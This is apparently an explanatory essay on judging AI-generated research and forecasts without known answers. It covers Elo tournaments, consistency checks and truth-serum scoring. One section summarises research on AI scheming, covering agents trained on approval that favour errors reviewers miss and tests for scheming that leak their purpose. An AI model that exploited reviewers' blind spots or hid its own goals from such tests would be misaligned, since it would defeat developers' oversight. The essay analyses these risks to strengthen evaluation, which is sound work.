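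The best human experts were also more careful about chance results. Early on, they measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions. It found no component new to the literature in those or in the human solutions, so the test provides little evidence about who would come up with a radically new idea.

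*TasteVal* also supplies the problem, so it does not address whether that problem was worth solving. A larger gap is that all of these studies include only ideas that were practical to test. Si and colleagues used ideas that one person could carry out within three months, and Sehwag and colleagues used experiments that a laboratory had already run and published. None covers an idea that would require a particle collider costing billions, a trial following patients for 30 years, or an instrument that does not yet exist.

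Even ideas that are affordable to test usually get tested only if someone finds them plausible. Suppose a foundation pays to test ideas that reviewers score 8 or higher, and 30% of them work. The scores may have been useful, or 30% of the ideas that scored 3 might have worked too. The foundation could find out only by also testing some of the ideas that scored low.

### Tournaments between hypotheses

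AI systems can generate hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) describes the harder problem as deciding which of many plausible candidates are correct or promising. Some developers use a tournament. Google DeepMind (2026) describes how Co-Scientist, its system for proposing scientific hypotheses, ranks them with Elo ratings, a method invented for chess players. AI judges compare hypotheses in pairs, and the winner of each match gains points from the loser. In the usual form, the expected chance that A beats B is

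E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

where R is the current rating. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (result − E). The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. A hypothesis with a lead of 200 points should win 76% of its matches. With K = 32, it gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

An AI judge's opinion decides each match in a hypothesis tournament, with no objective test of who won like checkmate in chess. Playing more matches doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers.

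The AI system in the first study by Si and colleagues also chose its ideas by tournament. When they tested its judge on proposals rewritten from conference papers, it told accepted papers from rejected ones 71.4% of the time. On the new ideas, the judge agreed with the human reviewers only slightly more often than chance. The conference's reviewers had seen finished work, so their verdicts were probably more consistent and easier to predict. The papers were also public, so the judge's training data may have included information about some of them.

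*Co-Scientist (Google)*, from Scripps AI Enablement, summarises the three cases that provide most of the laboratory evidence for Co-Scientist. The system suggested existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, and some of them selectively killed cancer cells in a dish. It ranked possible targets for treating liver scarring, and acting on some of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown tissues. It also proposed a mechanism for how bacteria acquire genes, the same one that a team at Imperial College London had discovered but not yet published.

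These cases show that the system can propose good hypotheses, but they are weak evidence for its rankings because the summary mentions no comparison with low-ranked hypotheses. If a third of all plausible drug candidates killed cancer cells in a dish, three chosen at random would include at least one success 70% of the time. People also share the credit. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that researchers regularly use their own judgment to steer Co-Scientist, and that the tested hypotheses were mostly straightforward matches between drugs and diseases. Success in the laboratory also leaves further testing to do. Nature Asia reports that treatments suggested by Robin, a similar system, would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

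A direct test would be to send a laboratory hypotheses from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, along with some chosen by experts, without saying which was which. If the ratings track truth, higher-rated hypotheses should succeed more often. Google's researchers have done something similar with difficult science questions whose answers were known, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. But this result may not hold for new hypotheses, whose truth nobody knows, because an AI judge may already have learned the answers to exam questions.

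### A CRISPR-like enzyme

A single scientific announcement can contain claims that need different kinds of checking. One example is Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of an enzyme system, which came after about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

The sequences are the easiest part to check, and checking them doesn't require trusting Claude or Anthropic. A biologist with access to the databases can look up the enzyme's gene, confirm that a long run of repeated DNA lies beside it, and compare the arrangement with known CRISPR systems.

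CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that the function was still unknown in early October. The resemblance to CRISPR suggests what to test, but such clues have misled biologists before. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's own repeats in 1987. In 2002, researchers proposed that the genes beside those repeats formed a DNA-repair system. Experiments published in 2007 showed that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses. A panel rating the DNA-repair hypothesis in 2002 could reasonably have scored it highly.

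The finding's novelty is in dispute. CNN quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

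Reviewers' novelty ratings would not settle this. A reviewer can refute a claim of novelty by finding one earlier paper, but a literature search can't reveal unpublished work. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show who found the system first. Determining whether Claude found it independently would require records of what the agents received and what people told them to look for. If the agents reached the same result independently, that would support the result even though it would no longer be new. For this reason, Google counts Co-Scientist's match with the unpublished bacterial work as a success.

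### Can a lack of rivals support a theory?

Some theories may go without a direct test for generations. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, makes its most distinctive predictions at energies far beyond any accelerator. Its defenders sometimes point out that nobody has found another theory that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether that failure is evidence for a theory. By an alternative they mean a different theory that meets the same scientific requirements and explains the same data. Their argument has these premises:

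1. Nobody knows how many alternatives exist, so a reasonable person gives some probability to several different numbers.
2. The fewer alternatives exist, the more likely it is that the theory agrees with all the relevant observations, including future ones.
3. The fewer alternatives exist, the more likely scientists are to search and find none.
4. The failed search affects the theory's chances only through what it reveals about the number of alternatives.
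5. Scientists may also fail because the problem is hard, but its difficulty is independent of how many alternatives exist.

From these premises (with the added condition that the number of alternatives makes a real difference in both 2 and 3), it follows that

P(theory | no alternative found) > P(theory)

The proof doesn't show how much the probability rises. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a theory has no alternatives and an 80% chance that it has four. Suppose also that exactly one theory, either this one or an alternative, is right, and that all are equally likely. The theory then starts with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. Now suppose that when four alternatives exist, scientists miss them all 10% of the time if the problem is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard. After a search that finds no alternatives, the theory's probability rises to 77% if the problem is easy, but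 only to 37% if it is hard.

Scientists usually don't know how hard the problem is. If they think easy and hard are equally likely, the failed search raises the theory's probability from 36% to 47% and the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 77%. So they learn more about the problem's difficulty than about the theory.

Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that later replaced their own. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light needed a medium, the aether, to travel through. They had not thought of special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. If scientists routinely miss alternatives that exist, premise 3 may be true but have little effect.

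Someone can also reject premise 1. Many philosophers hold that infinitely many theories fit any set of data. Someone certain of this would learn nothing from a failed search for alternatives, because it couldn't change their view of how many exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger can reply that they count only theories that differ substantially and meet the scientific requirements, and there may be few or no such theories.

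Oriti, in *No Alternative to Proliferation*, worries that if physicists treat the lack of rivals as support for a theory, they will have less reason to look for rivals, which makes the lack of rivals weaker support. Rovelli, in *The Dangers of Non-Empirical Confirmation*, objects to the word "confirmation". In Bayesian philosophy, evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, even from 36% to 37%, but most people would take a "confirmed" theory to be one they can rely on.

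Dawid's best answer is to look at a field's track record. If theories that physicists accepted for lack of rivals have often passed later tests, that is a reason to think physicists in that field rarely overlook good alternatives. For example, physicists proposed the Higgs particle in 1964, saw no equally satisfactory way to complete their theory, and found the particle in 2012. But the record must also include the failures, and someone has to decide which past theories are similar enough to count.

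AI systems could search for alternatives with less effort than people can, though the number of attempts may overstate how widely they have searched. Si and colleagues' system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. An AI system's failure to find an alternative is good evidence that none exists only if the system would probably have found one that did. Researchers could estimate how likely that is by testing the system on past problems whose solutions it has not seen.

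### When research looks sound and is wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI-generated research can be convincing and badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They focus on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Some developers hope AI agents will do more and more of this work and eventually help estimate whether the next, more capable system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own.

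The argument begins with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is judging from a safety test how a system will behave after release, when researchers can't safely release it to find out. Agents that learn from human judgments on such tasks will make mistakes, and training on approval will favour the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Some mistakes may also be unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

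Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the risk that a system is scheming starts at 50%, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rest on one assumption about how AI systems work, which still has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the studies provide no evidence and the risk remains 50%. The overall risk is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%, about 50 times the risk if the studies were independent.

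Most sciences correct such errors over time, as physics did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research may not be able to, because an error could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. A wrong hypothesis about the new enzyme, by contrast, might waste a few months of a laboratory's work.

Current AI agents make mistakes that their own checks miss. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 56 research problems that physicists had already worked on. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27.4% of its attempts. Physicists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's failures attributed 48% of them partly to a lack of rigorous reasoning. In a typical case, the agent tested its result with a method that depended on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the test could not expose the mistake. The reviewers could find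 these errors because they knew the problems well and had reference answers, which they would not have for a new question.

One reply is that human research contains undetected errors too, so AI research only has to be better. Bowkis and colleagues accept the comparison but expect AI errors to be harder to spot, partly because reviewers will have far more work to check and agents built from the same model may repeat one another's mistakes. Nobody can confirm this prediction by counting the errors that people have missed.

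Developers could also train agents on questions with checkable answers, such as the results of existing experiments, and hope that the skill carries over to harder work. But without some way to check the harder work, they can't tell whether it has. Developers could instead divide a hard judgment into smaller ones, as some forms of debate do. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But they argue that experts will still disagree about some parts, and that existing methods lack a way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have less to check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would show how much information the studies had kept.

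They also propose measuring how well reviewers catch deliberately planted errors. Suppose one team plants 100 errors in a set of papers, and reviewers find 60 of them along with 30 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as likely to be found as planted ones, the papers contained 50 genuine errors and 20 remain. If they are half as likely to be found, there were 100 and 70 remain. The second estimate may be more accurate for AI systems trained on human approval, because their training has already discouraged the errors that reviewers notice.

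## What can consistency checks reveal without the right answer?

A consistency check tests whether answers to logically related questions fit together. It can sometimes prove that an AI system has made a mistake, even when the evaluator doesn't know the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one number is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through its group. An evaluator can spot this contradiction before the tournament is over, but can't tell from it which number to change.

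Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are, then search for cases where the model's answers violate that relation.

They tried it first on chess, where the best programs play far better than any person, so nobody can reliably say whether a program has evaluated a difficult position correctly. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. The program Leela Chess Zero scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). On 200,000 positions of this kind, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances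 at 68%. After Black played the move Leela recommended, the estimate fell to 0%. Such failures were rare, but when the researchers used an algorithm to evolve positions that Leela would score inconsistently, they found up to nine times as many.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events years away. In some forecasts, sports records got worse over time, which is impossible. When GPT-4 gave probabilities for an event and its opposite, the total was off from 100% by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Models can give different answers to the same question by chance, so the researchers also repeated questions word for word. Chance explained less than a fifth of the large differences between answers to paraphrased questions.

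In the third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when they made the record worse, for example by adding a crime. People may disagree about who deserves bail, but hardly anyone would argue that a worse record should help a suspect get it.

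### Rules for linked forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed the forecasting test much further. They used ten rules, all of which follow from the laws of probability. Five of them show the range:

| Rule | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 30% and 70% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 30% and 30% |
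| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | If A is 80% and B is 70%, both together must be 50–70% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 40% × 50% = 20% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 10% × 15% + 1.8% × 85% ≈ 3% |

In the last example, the cyberattack case from the discussion of AI risk, someone who would raise their estimate after an attack also had to lower it if no attack came.

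An automated pipeline produces the questions, starting with single questions from forecasting sites, news articles or a language model. A language model then writes linked versions, such as the opposite of a question or a combination of two. When the pipeline combines questions, another model call scores how relevant they are to each other, to avoid pairing unrelated topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A further call rejects groups that lack the intended logical relation. The forecaster then answers each question without seeing the others, and a program measures how badly the answers conflict.

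The check's reliability depends on the quality of the questions. In one of the paper's examples, the question's title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but the detailed conditions allow until 31 December 2030. A linked question based on the title rather than the conditions would have a different deadline, so a forecaster could reasonably give it a different probability.

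### Measuring inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

No AI forecaster is perfectly consistent, so evaluators need to know how serious a contradiction is. Paleka and colleagues imagine that the forecaster posts its probabilities as prices in a betting market, and that a trader can change them. If the trader moves the probability of what actually happens from p₀ to p₁, the trader earns

ln(p₁ / p₀)

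dollars, which is a loss if the trader moved it down. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens.

Suppose the forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, and the trader moves both prices to 0.5. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.18 on the first price, since ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.18. The trader gains 0.22 on the second, since the move raised the probability that the opposite would not happen from 0.4 to 0.5, and ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. If the event doesn't happen, the gain and loss swap between the two prices, so the trader gains a total of 0.04 either way.

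In general, if the forecaster gives a to the event and b to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

For 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, which gives a profit of about 0.01. For 0.6 and 0.6, each root is 0.490, and the profit is about 0.04. Doubling the excess over 100% from 10 points to 20 roughly quadruples the profit. If b equals 1 − a, the roots add up to exactly 1 and the profit is zero.

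Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which allows for small random differences between answers. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who gives 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its opposite also misses 1 by 0.10, but the profit is 0.057. This makes sense because the two answers imply an 11% and a 1% chance that the event won't happen, a much larger proportional difference than between 50% and 60%. The measure also puts all ten rules on the same scale, so evaluators can add up the results.

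A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the inconsistency of models' forecasts about stock returns by calculating the largest such profit. Inconsistency increased when the events had richer logical connections, and adding irrelevant details to the questions could make it ten times worse.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

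Paleka and colleagues compared inconsistency with the Brier score on questions that resolved in mid-2024. They had 15 forecasting setups, some of them the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and they left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. In the table, a positive correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
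|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule is impressive, but its correlation exceeded 0.9 on only one of the two question sets. Negation and paraphrase seemed useful on one set and nearly useless on the other. With so few forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance, and the highest figure in a large table is probably partly luck too.

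Better models also tend to be better at most things. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The conditional rule correlated more strongly than the exam on both sets, so it probably measures something more specific than general ability. It may be informative because it is hard to satisfy with uninformative answers. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%, and a trader could use the gap to guarantee a profit of 0.07.

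Inconsistency may also help locate errors within one model's answers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, a more general form of the expected-evidence rule. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models, and persistent inconsistency on an item was a sign that the model was wrong about it. An evaluator with limited time could therefore send those items to a specialist first.

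### Why forcing consistency may not help

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, it seems natural to make forecasts consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a system that does this for GPT-4o mini. For each question, it generates linked questions, collects the model's forecasts for all of them, and works out what prices the trader would set. It then replaces the original forecast with the trader's price. The researchers applied the process up to four times over and measured the results on the news questions:

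| Rule enforced | Violation of that rule | Violation of the conditional rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the rule it enforced. Enforcing the negation rule more than doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Enforcing the expected evidence rule made the forecasts slightly more accurate and reduced violations of most other rules. The researchers concluded that the corrections did not reliably improve accuracy or reduce violations of rules they did not enforce.

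Removing a contradiction can guarantee a better score for a set of forecasts as a whole, but not for each forecast in it. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set scores better in every possible outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives both an event and its opposite a probability of 0.6. Changing both to 0.5 improves the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25 whether or not the event happens. But if it happens, the score for the event itself worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, while the score for its opposite improves from 0.36 to 0.25. Someone who only wanted to know about the event would have been better off with the original forecast.

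Consistency can be a good measure of forecasters but a poor target for them. Among forecasters that nobody has adjusted to be consistent, the ones that know more and reason more carefully tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But a developer who rewards consistency directly also rewards any easier way to get it, such as answering 50% to everything or converting each question to the same standard wording before guessing. These shortcuts improve the score without teaching the forecaster anything about the world.

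Fluri and colleagues had already seen a hint of this. They told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, which cut large negation errors from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. Large paraphrase errors rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, though the increase may be due to chance. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI system invent checks that the forecaster is likely to fail, so that the forecaster can't prepare for a fixed list.

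### Using the reasons behind the numbers

A newer study, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), had more success. It starts from a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it worse. The numbers alone can't show which case applies, but the forecaster's reasons might. For example, the forecaster may have used a recent poll for one forecast and overlooked it for the other.

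The researchers took 1,587 questions from the ForecastBench test that appeared between May and July 2026, and had GPT-5.1 answer them with the help of a news search. They generated linked questions and trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise each number. Its training rewarded accuracy on past questions, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts. They then tried leaving out parts of the method and compared it with simpler corrections. The last column covers questions whose probabilities must add up to 100%:

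| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The full method made forecasts more accurate and more consistent, but the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to have come from consistency. Removing the reward for consistency left accuracy about the same. Without the reasoning, the forecasts became almost as consistent, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. When the researchers gave the model ten separate attempts at the same question instead of linked questions, the Brier score still improved by 8.9%. The model had probably learned mainly how to weigh GPT-5.1's evidence. Someone who needs forecasts that don't contradict one another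 still benefits, since Yuan and colleagues show that consistency needn't reduce accuracy.

The study may also help explain why enforcing negation made forecasts worse in the earlier experiment. GPT-5.1's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152, but its forecasts for the opposite events were worse, at 0.176. If other models are also worse at questions phrased as opposites, averaging in those answers would tend to make the original forecasts less accurate.

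Training for accuracy doesn't necessarily fix every inconsistency either. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 groups of linked questions, built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028, to let people compare forecasters before the outcomes are known. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used these questions to test its forecasting model before and after training on real outcomes. Violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% for the conjunction rule, but rose by 46% for negation.

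The correlations between consistency and accuracy come from questions that resolved within months, and they may not hold for forecasts made years ahead. If researchers store today's forecasts, they can check in 2028 whether the most consistent forecasters were also the most accurate over several years. For forecasts about 2060 or 2100, they could also check whether the long-term risks match the compounded yearly risks, which some of the human forecasts in Tetlock's study did not.

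### What cleaner water is worth

Economists have long had to judge answers that they can't check. A cleaner river has no market price, so they ask people how they would vote on a policy that would improve the water and raise their taxes. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, argue that the tests economists developed for such surveys also apply to AI models. They list several kinds of validity, along with related properties:

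| Property | Question to ask about an AI model |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task pose the question it is supposed to pose, or could the model be recalling a published answer? |
| Theoretical validity | Do the answers respond to what should matter and ignore what shouldn't? |
| Convergent validity | Do different ways of asking lead to the same conclusion? |
| Criterion validity | Does the model act in line with what it says? |
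| Reliability | Do results stay the same across repeated runs and versions of the model? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the setup reward telling users what they want to hear? |
| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently when it believes the stakes are real? |

The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a policy that would tax the household every year for five years. The researchers varied the improvement in water quality, the region, the household's income and the tax, which ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year, and collected 16,200 votes. They defined a policy's value as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes.

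Asking the model to act as an adviser makes its failures easier to interpret. A person who would pay less for a larger improvement may be tired or confused, or may not have thought about the difference. These reasons don't excuse an adviser, so Alexander and Kling count it as a mistake when a model recommends that the household pay less for the policy that achieves more.

The simplest test was whether support fell as the tax rose. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round trials, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that tax level. The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted yes 0% and 8% of the time at $3,000.

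Scope tests check whether a larger good is worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. All the models did well when one policy included everything in another and more, with a single violation that could be noise. They differed more on a geographical version, in which improving the whole study region should be worth at least as much as improving only the household's own watershed within it. The two newest models passed every comparison the researchers could score, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower value on the whole region in five of eight. Values also never fell as income rose. These results slightly overstate the models' consistency, because the researchers couldn't score a comparison when both values were above the $3,000 limit.

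The newest models passed every theoretical test that could be scored, but the dollar values they gave policies were far from people's. People in the original survey were willing to pay an average of $316 a year to improve the local watershed by one level on a six-level scale. The estimate was $1,155 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Across all the policies, the two models' values averaged about four and six times the human ones. The models' values also rose much faster with income than people's usually do.

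The human figures can't be treated as correct answers, because people in such surveys don't actually pay the tax they vote for, and there may be no single correct value for a clean river. But a household following GPT-5.6 Terra's advice would accept taxes that most people in the survey would have rejected, and none of the theoretical tests detects this. Alexander and Kling point out that a simple rule of thumb could pass them all. Suppose a model always recommends paying up to 0.5% of income for a small improvement, more for a larger improvement or a larger region, and less for a distant watershed. It would pass, and it would still pass if the 0.5% became 2% and every other value also quadrupled.

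Asking a question in a different way can reveal a problem that the theoretical tests miss. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for the highest tax worth paying, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted for every policy at $3,000. Letting it reason first made its answers 2.8 times as high.

Similar tests could work for restored texts. A model's confidence in the restoration "in year" should usually fall if someone hides more of the surrounding inscription, and it shouldn't change if the stone gets a new catalogue number. A model that failed either test would be hard to trust, regardless of the original wording.

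### Perfectly coherent and badly wrong

Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Fluri and colleagues compare it to software testing, where finding no bugs doesn't mean there are none. Even a forecaster that passed every possible check could be wrong. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains that, by de Finetti's theorem, nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against a set of probabilities exactly when some coherent set of beliefs would produce them. Those beliefs don't have to match the real world.

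Suppose it rains on one day in five, independently of the day before. Every morning, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of a dry day. Asked about the next two days, the forecaster gives a 64% chance of rain on both, which is 80% × 80%. These answers satisfy every consistency rule, and no trader can be certain of a profit on any given day. But the forecaster's Brier score is 0.52, where lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

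A second forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain and an 85% chance of a dry day. These add up to 110%, which would let a trader guarantee a profit of 0.016, so this forecaster fails the negation check. Its Brier score is 0.16 on each question, almost as good as anyone can do without knowing which days will be wet. An evaluator who looked only at consistency would choose the first forecaster.

An evaluator of weather forecasts would notice the mistake after a few weeks, but with forecasts about 2060 that would take decades. One forecaster can give a permanently crewed Mars base a 15% chance and another 85%, and each can have perfectly consistent answers about rockets, budgets and earlier landings. Checking either forecaster's answers against one another will not show which forecast is more accurate.

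## Can agreement among independent judges stand in for the truth?

Economists have devised schemes for questions whose answers nobody can check. These schemes compare different people's answers, whereas consistency checks compare one forecaster's answers with one another.

The simplest scheme is output agreement, which rewards two people for giving the same answer. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players saw the same picture and scored if their labels matched. The game was a cheap way to label pictures, but players did best by guessing what their partner would write. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", since few partners will know the species.

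Suppose an epigrapher is 70% sure that the Cyprus stone said "in year", but expects four out of five colleagues to repeat the published edition. Under output agreement, "in year" would match a random colleague's answer 20% of the time, and the edition's reading would match 80% of the time. The epigrapher therefore earns more by reporting the edition's reading, even though the evaluator wanted the epigrapher's own opinion.

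### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed a scheme that pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Someone who gives answer k receives

score = ln( x(k) / g(k) ) + α × Σ x(j) × ln( y(j) / x(j) )

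Here x(k) is the share of people who gave answer k, and g(k) is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share. The first part is positive if the person's answer is more common than people predicted. The second part is a penalty for predicting the shares badly, and α sets its weight. Its sum covers every possible answer j, and y(j) is the person's own prediction of the share for j.

This can reward honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who finds "in year" convincing has a reason to think other specialists will too, and so tends to expect more support for it than someone who finds it unconvincing. To that person, "in year" looks like the answer that will be more popular than the group predicts.

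*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) turns the same idea into a rule for choosing an answer. Its main example is the question "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, yes or no?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

In one of the paper's models, 20 people out of 21 (95%) would say yes if Philadelphia really were the capital. Because it isn't, some people have heard of Harrisburg's role, and only two-thirds say yes. Everyone in the model knows these two percentages and starts out favouring yes by 7 to 5, but nobody knows which situation is real. Each person then updates on their own impression:

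- People who say yes are 67% sure. They predict that 86% will say yes, since 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67% is about 86%.
- People who say no are 83% sure. They predict that 71% will say yes.

The average prediction is that 19% will vote no, but 33% do. "No" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct even though twice as many voted yes.

The same model shows why the truth serum rewards honesty. Leaving out the part for predictions, people can expect these scores:

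| | If they answer yes | If they answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Person who thinks yes | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| Person who thinks no | −0.14 | 0.32 |

Both kinds of people expect to do better by saying what they think, and neither needs to know the capital.

Confidence could not have replaced the predictions. The paper models a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, in which the same shares of people say yes and no, with the same confidence, as in the first. But people predict, on average, that only 42% will say yes, so yes is surprisingly popular, and Columbia is the capital. A rule that used only votes and confidence would give both questions the same answer and so get one of them wrong.

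Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with known answers. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also corrected a bias among art professionals, who knew that expensive works are rare and so tended to guess low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Under the rule, about a quarter of the votes was enough to classify a work as expensive.

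Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for claims that nobody can verify, such as counterfactual questions in history and law. They say its main limit is that it finds the answer best supported by what the respondents know, which can be wrong if their evidence is misleading. Before anyone found the fragments from Antioch, a poll of Latinists about the missing word in the *Res Gestae* could have selected *auctoritate* only if some of them already had reason to prefer it.

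The rule also depends on people predicting each other's answers sensibly. If 6% of people believe the Moon landings were faked and the average prediction is 4%, the rule selects "faked" as the correct answer. People who knew how many believers to expect if the landings were real, and how many if they were faked, wouldn't predict too low a number, but real respondents may well underestimate a group they rarely meet.

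### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If the other group is carefully trying to find the truth, the best way to predict its answer is usually to look for the truth too. The existential-risk tournament used a similar reward for forecasts about 2100.

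The paper illustrates the danger with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Once they all give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody can gain by changing theirs alone. The prize therefore gives them no reason to prefer the careful answer to the lazy one.

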